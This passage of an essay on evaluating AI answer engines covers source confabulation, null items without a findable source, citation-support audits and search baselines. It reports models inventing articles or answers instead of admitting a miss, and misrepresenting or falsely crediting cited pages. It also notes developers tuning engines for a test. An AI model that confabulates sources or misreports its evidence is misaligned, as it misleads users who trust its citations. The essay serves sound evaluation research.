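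Even the combined figure is a share of the errors, not a miss rate. The 1,071 errors in these two types are only 8.5% of all responses, but the chatbots must have missed the right information more often than that, because a model that finds nothing can still choose the right option. If they still answered correctly in 57% of those cases, roughly the average with search off, 1,071 errors would correspond to about 2,500 misses, or 20% of responses. This estimate is rough, and the questions they missed were probably harder to guess, which would make the true number smaller.

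The main test cannot measure the second rate because none of its five options was "I don't know", so a model that found nothing had no reason to abstain. The same researchers also tested altered questions, which contained a false detail and did offer that option. The models differed much more on these. Four that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified 78% of the false details in its reasoning but gave the right final answer only 46% of the time. A model can evidently identify a problem and still respond badly to it, so a tester should score the final answer rather than the reasoning before it.

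### Answering from a related page

Source substitution is the hardest case to classify. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, describes a BBC Hindi article which reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. A chatbot asked about this found an English-language industry site that put the figure at 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. Suzgun and colleagues say this is not hallucination in the usual sense, because the model did not invent the figure.

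That is reasonable for a factual question. The chatbot substituted a source but did not confabulate, because a page it had fetched supported the answer. If it had said that BBC Hindi gave the figure as 10%, it would also have confabulated, because no page it had fetched supported that claim.

An article's similar subject is no evidence that an exact quotation came from it. ChatGPT credited a passage from an Orlando Sentinel letter to a Time article that did not contain it, so the attribution was unsupported even if ChatGPT's search returned that article. A log would show whether ChatGPT took the article's title from a page or from memory, which matters for repairing the system but not for classifying the answer.

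The distinction can change the second rate considerably. In the invented record, the engine gave 35 wrong answers after searching and missing the target. If 25 of them named a page from its results, a tester who didn't count those 25 as confabulation would report it after 35 of 80 misses, or 44%. For quotations, the figure should be 60 of 80, or 75%, if none of the cited pages contained the passage.

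Some wrong attributions have support. An engine may cite a plagiarised copy, or it may repeat an error from a site that quotes the passage and credits the wrong newspaper. The tester should list these answers separately and not count them as confabulations.

For factual questions, someone has to check case by case whether the search results support the answer, because an answer can share a few words with a page that doesn't support it. In the experiment with deleted Wikipedia articles, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage that the search had returned.

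Suzgun and colleagues count both of the following answers as wrong, but only the second was supported by evidence. One question asked when a Canadian town councillor learned that his wife had survived a school shooting. Gemini 3 Pro took the time the lockdown began, added the "more than two hours" before the evacuation, and answered 15:30. No source it described gave a time for the councillor, and the BBC's answer was after 17:00. Another question asked for the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*, which the BBC had reported as about six million. Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from Wikipedia's figures for each season and answered five million.

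## What the results say about ordinary questions

Few people ask an answer engine where a quotation came from. They are more likely to ask what a symptom means or whether a story is true. OpenAI called the Tow Center's test atypical for this reason, and Google similarly called the queries in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) "rare".

How often an engine misses the source of a quotation is probably a poor guide to how it handles other questions, because finding a quotation depends on exact words. Its behavior after a miss could be a better guide, since any search can fail to find the evidence.

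### Why the results might transfer

Ordinary questions often lack evidence too. The event may be too recent, the best page may block the engine, or the question may rest on a false premise. A quotation test makes the resulting errors easy to see. If an engine invents an article because its training rewarded guessing, it will probably guess on ordinary questions as well.

*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), the study of Canadian news from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, provides some evidence of this. For its largest run, on the 2,267 stories, the researchers switched off web search. Some of the stories broke after a model's training data ended, so the right response was to say that the model had no information about them. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave a substantive account of 72% of these stories, and 69% of those accounts were inaccurate. When asked about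 a water crisis in Calgary caused by a broken water main, it described flash floods. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a substantive response for only 7%.

These stories work much like null items, and the difference between the two models is large. But the companies' larger models guessed less often (24% for OpenAI's), and none of the models could search. The study also included no quotations, so it does not show whether the same models would invent sources for them.

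Adding search may make guessing more common. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on yearly tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Ten leading chatbots refused 31% of questions about false news claims in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained live search. The share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35% over that year. The companies also changed their models during this time, so search may not be the only cause.

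### Why they might not

Small differences in wording can change whether an engine searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) examined questions that went beyond what the models had learned in training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% to 99% of those that contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but on only 77% to 82% of the rest. Search rates also vary by subject; Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT searched more often for prompts about travel than about health. A request to find an article is close to an instruction to search, so a quotation test may understate how often the engine answers other questions from memory.

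Finding one known thing also differs from exploring. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people searched for live events. Those looking for a specific artist, venue or team did as well with a chat interface as with ordinary filters, but those who were browsing valued their choices less when they had only the chat. The experiment measured satisfaction instead of citations, but it shows that success at finding known items does not necessarily carry over to exploring.

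Different versions of a product can give different results on the same questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared a chat interface with the developer interface on the SafetyBench benchmark. With search on, the chat interface was right 84.4% of the time and the developer interface 80.6%. With search off, the chat interface was the less accurate of the two.

Developers can also tune an engine for the test. A rule that searches for any long pasted passage in quotation marks would raise the score on quotations and change nothing else. Companies already fix responses to individual queries. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses.

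A tester can detect fixes to individual queries by publishing half the items and keeping the rest secret. If an engine later improves only on the published half, the developer has probably patched those items. A rule that handles all quotations would improve results on both halves, so the tester would also need other kinds of question to detect it.

### A study that would decide it

The most direct study would test the same engines on both quotations and ordinary questions. For example, each engine could get 100 quotations with no source and 100 ordinary questions with no findable answer, such as how many people attended a festival that never took place. It would also get solvable items of both kinds. If the engines that invent sources for quotations also invent answers to ordinary questions, the quotation test is a useful shortcut.

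This requires many engines. With eight, as in the Tow Center's second test, the correlation between the two error rates would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20, 0.44 would be enough. Products from one company share components, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent engines.

A correlation could also mean only that some engines are better at everything. The tester should therefore compare successive versions of several engines. If a new version invents far fewer sources for quotations but still invents as many answers to ordinary questions, its developer has probably improved only quotation lookup. None of the audits described below tested the same engines on both kinds of question, so they provide only indirect evidence.

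### Do the cited pages support the answers?

A link in a research report can work and lead to a relevant page that does not support the sentence citing it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports on 130 research questions. A language model compared each cited sentence with the page it cited. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked. The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cited a page on the right topic at least 80% of the time, but the page supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases.

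When the models could search more, the pages they cited supported a smaller share of their sentences. The cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's sentences when it could make only two tool calls, such as searches, and 17% when it could make up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the models struggle to keep facts straight across many sources. The method may exaggerate the problem because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. A quotation test would miss this kind of error because the model only has to name the right article.

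Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, did better in another audit. NPR cites a finding that about one claim in nine lacks support, which comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Google produced overviews for 7,583 of them, which the researchers split into 98,020 claims. A language model compared each claim with all the pages that the overview cited:

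- 7.0% of the claims appeared in none of the pages.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page.
- 1.4% concerned a point on which the cited pages disagreed.

The true rate may be lower than this total of 11.0%. The researchers did not read pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them.

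The same product did much worse on difficult medical questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic health conversations. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations (95% interval, 45% to 69%). By contrast, Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of the claims in overviews about health.

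Part of this difference comes from the methods. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against the pages attached to it. The studies also used different judges and were five months apart. But the HealthBench questions were also longer and harder, and support was lower for the more complex ones. If one product's support rate depends this much on the health questions people ask, no quotation test can predict a single rate for ordinary use.

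Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. How well the cited pages supported an overview had almost no correlation with its accuracy and completeness (0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40% of the available points, and those with citations scored 39%. One possible reason is that the model writes its answer from memory and then looks for pages to cite. In that case, better citations would not make the answers more accurate.

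Choosing a good source and reporting it faithfully are also separate skills. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, gave ten models 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask each other for expert advice. Of the 761,495 citations they could check, 30.6% misrepresented the source, mostly by attributing something to it that it did not contain. GPT-5 cited an unsuitable type of source 8.0% of the time but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources. Claude Haiku cited an unsuitable type more often, 30.1% of the time, but misrepresented only 12.3% of its sources.

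A quotation test alone would probably make GPT-5 look better than it is. However, models from the same company behaved alike, and differences between companies explained 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality. One model's result may therefore help predict how the company's other models perform, even if it does little to predict performance on other questions.

### Sources that get no credit

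An engine can also use a source without naming it. In a second run, with search on, Bridgman and Owen asked four models about 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026. When the questions mentioned only the topic, 29% to 69% of responses linked to a Canadian news site, depending on the model, but only 1% to 16% named the outlet.

When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, 74% to 97% of responses named the outlet. Part of that increase is trivial, because a model can name the outlet by repeating the question. But wording clearly affects how much credit a source gets. A quotation test explicitly asks for the publisher, so it overstates the credit sources get in ordinary answers.

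Strauss and colleagues also used their conversation logs, from March and April 2025, to count the pages that engines visited but did not cite. Perplexity's models visited a median of ten pages per answer and cited a median of five. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. For GPT-4o, the median gap between pages visited and pages cited was zero, but the researchers suspect that OpenAI's logs listed only cited pages.

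The study treats every page in a log as relevant, although some of the uncited pages may have contributed nothing. A known-item task, such as finding the source of a quotation, avoids this uncertainty. If the log includes the article that contains the quotation but the engine cites a different page, the tester knows which page it should have cited.

None of these audits compared the engine's answers with what a simple search would have told the user. Two of them collected ordinary search results but used them only to compare sources.

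| Audit | Search baseline | What a full baseline could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | None | Whether an easily found page supported the claims that the cited page did not |
| Xu and colleagues | First page of results, for credibility and overlap | Whether those results supported the unsupported claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Top five results, for quality and overlap | How the top results scored on the physicians' criteria |
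| Seo and colleagues | None | Whether ordinary search returned equally unsuitable sources |
| Bridgman and Owen | None | Whether the original article was easy to find |
| Strauss and colleagues | None | Whether the uncited pages were ones that any search would return |

Checking unsupported claims against ordinary search results would help most. If a top result supports the claim, the engine may have had good evidence and cited the wrong page. If none of the results do, confabulation is more likely.

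With partial baselines, the comparison also depends on how many search results are included. Xu and colleagues rated the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. The overviews' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the whole first page of results. But the first result alone averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the overviews' sources on the same queries.

### A search baseline on ordinary questions

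In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared answers from three search engines with those from the same companies' AI summaries. They used 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs and counted the first result that gave a clear yes or no as the search engine's answer.

If unclear answers count as errors, the search engines were right on 61.6% to 71.8% of the questions and the AI summaries on 56.3% to 61.3%. Search led mainly because it gave a clear answer more often. About a fifth of the summaries were unclear, but clear answers from any of the systems were right roughly three quarters of the time. Whether search was better therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

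The comparison is also less informative than it looks. The right answer was "yes" for 8,385 of the questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 69%, more than any of the AI summaries. When the right answer was "no", the search engines' clear answers were right only 32% to 45% of the time. On ordinary questions, a tester should check that the search baseline beats a trivial rule such as always answering "yes".

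### When the engine beats search

Simple search did worse than chatbots in a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

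In the comparison with search, a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, although one good link was enough for a search engine to pass. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did.

Some of the questions were hard for a search that matches words. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. The pages that best match such a question may well be spreading the false story. A chatbot can reject the premise, compare the reliability of its sources and search in other languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that some false claims had been debunked only in Turkish, and that a chatbot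 had found and summarised the Turkish source.

A search baseline deliberately lacks these abilities, so it shows what a user could get with almost no skill. It cannot set an upper limit on what an engine should achieve, and beating it does not excuse the engine's remaining errors. NewsGuard's researchers had written a fact-check for each of the 15 stories, so careful people could get all of them right, while the chatbots fell short on about a quarter of their answers. To estimate the upper limit, a tester can use experts with plenty of time or an oracle condition.

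The search baseline can still help identify difficult questions even when it performs worse than the language models overall. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) found that search engines also failed more often on the questions that language models tended to get wrong.

Tests of false stories also treat refusals differently from quotation tests. NewsGuard reports in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which the audit counts as a failure. Declining is the right response to a quotation with no source, so failure rates from the two kinds of test can't be compared.

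### When engines match the baseline

As engines improve, many may find nearly every quotation that a simple search can find. The test is then saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the engines. Suppose the baseline finds all 200 quotations, one engine misses two, and another misses six. If the two engines miss different quotations, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time even if they were equally accurate.

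Null items matter more here. Suppose users ask an engine about 1,000 quotations, 100 of which have no source. The engine correctly identifies the sources of 98% of the other 900 and names a wrong source for the remaining 18. If it also names a source for 90 of the 100 that have none, 108 of its 990 attributions, or 11%, are wrong. Most of those errors come from quotations without a source, so a test made only of quotations that have sources would give an error rate of 2%.

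A tester can also make the real items harder while keeping the same target articles, much as TREC did with scanning errors. The tester might cut a 40-word passage to eight words, then paraphrase it, then translate it into another language. The tester should also run the baseline at every level of difficulty to see where the items stop being easy. The harder set should not be built from items that one engine got wrong, because that would make that engine look worse than its rivals.

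Answer engines may also do worse in languages that search indexes cover less. Bridgman and Owen tried two French-language articles in the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Neither product found the one from Radio-Canada, and they found the one from La Presse Canadienne only through English versions. Two articles are little evidence, but the chatbots' lower accuracy on Hindi news also suggests that good results in English may not carry over to other languages.

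The baseline for such a test must search in the article's language. If it finds a French article that the engine misses, the engine may have searched in English or used an index with less French material. If both miss it, the article may not be in either index, and the useful measure is whether the engine reports that it found nothing.
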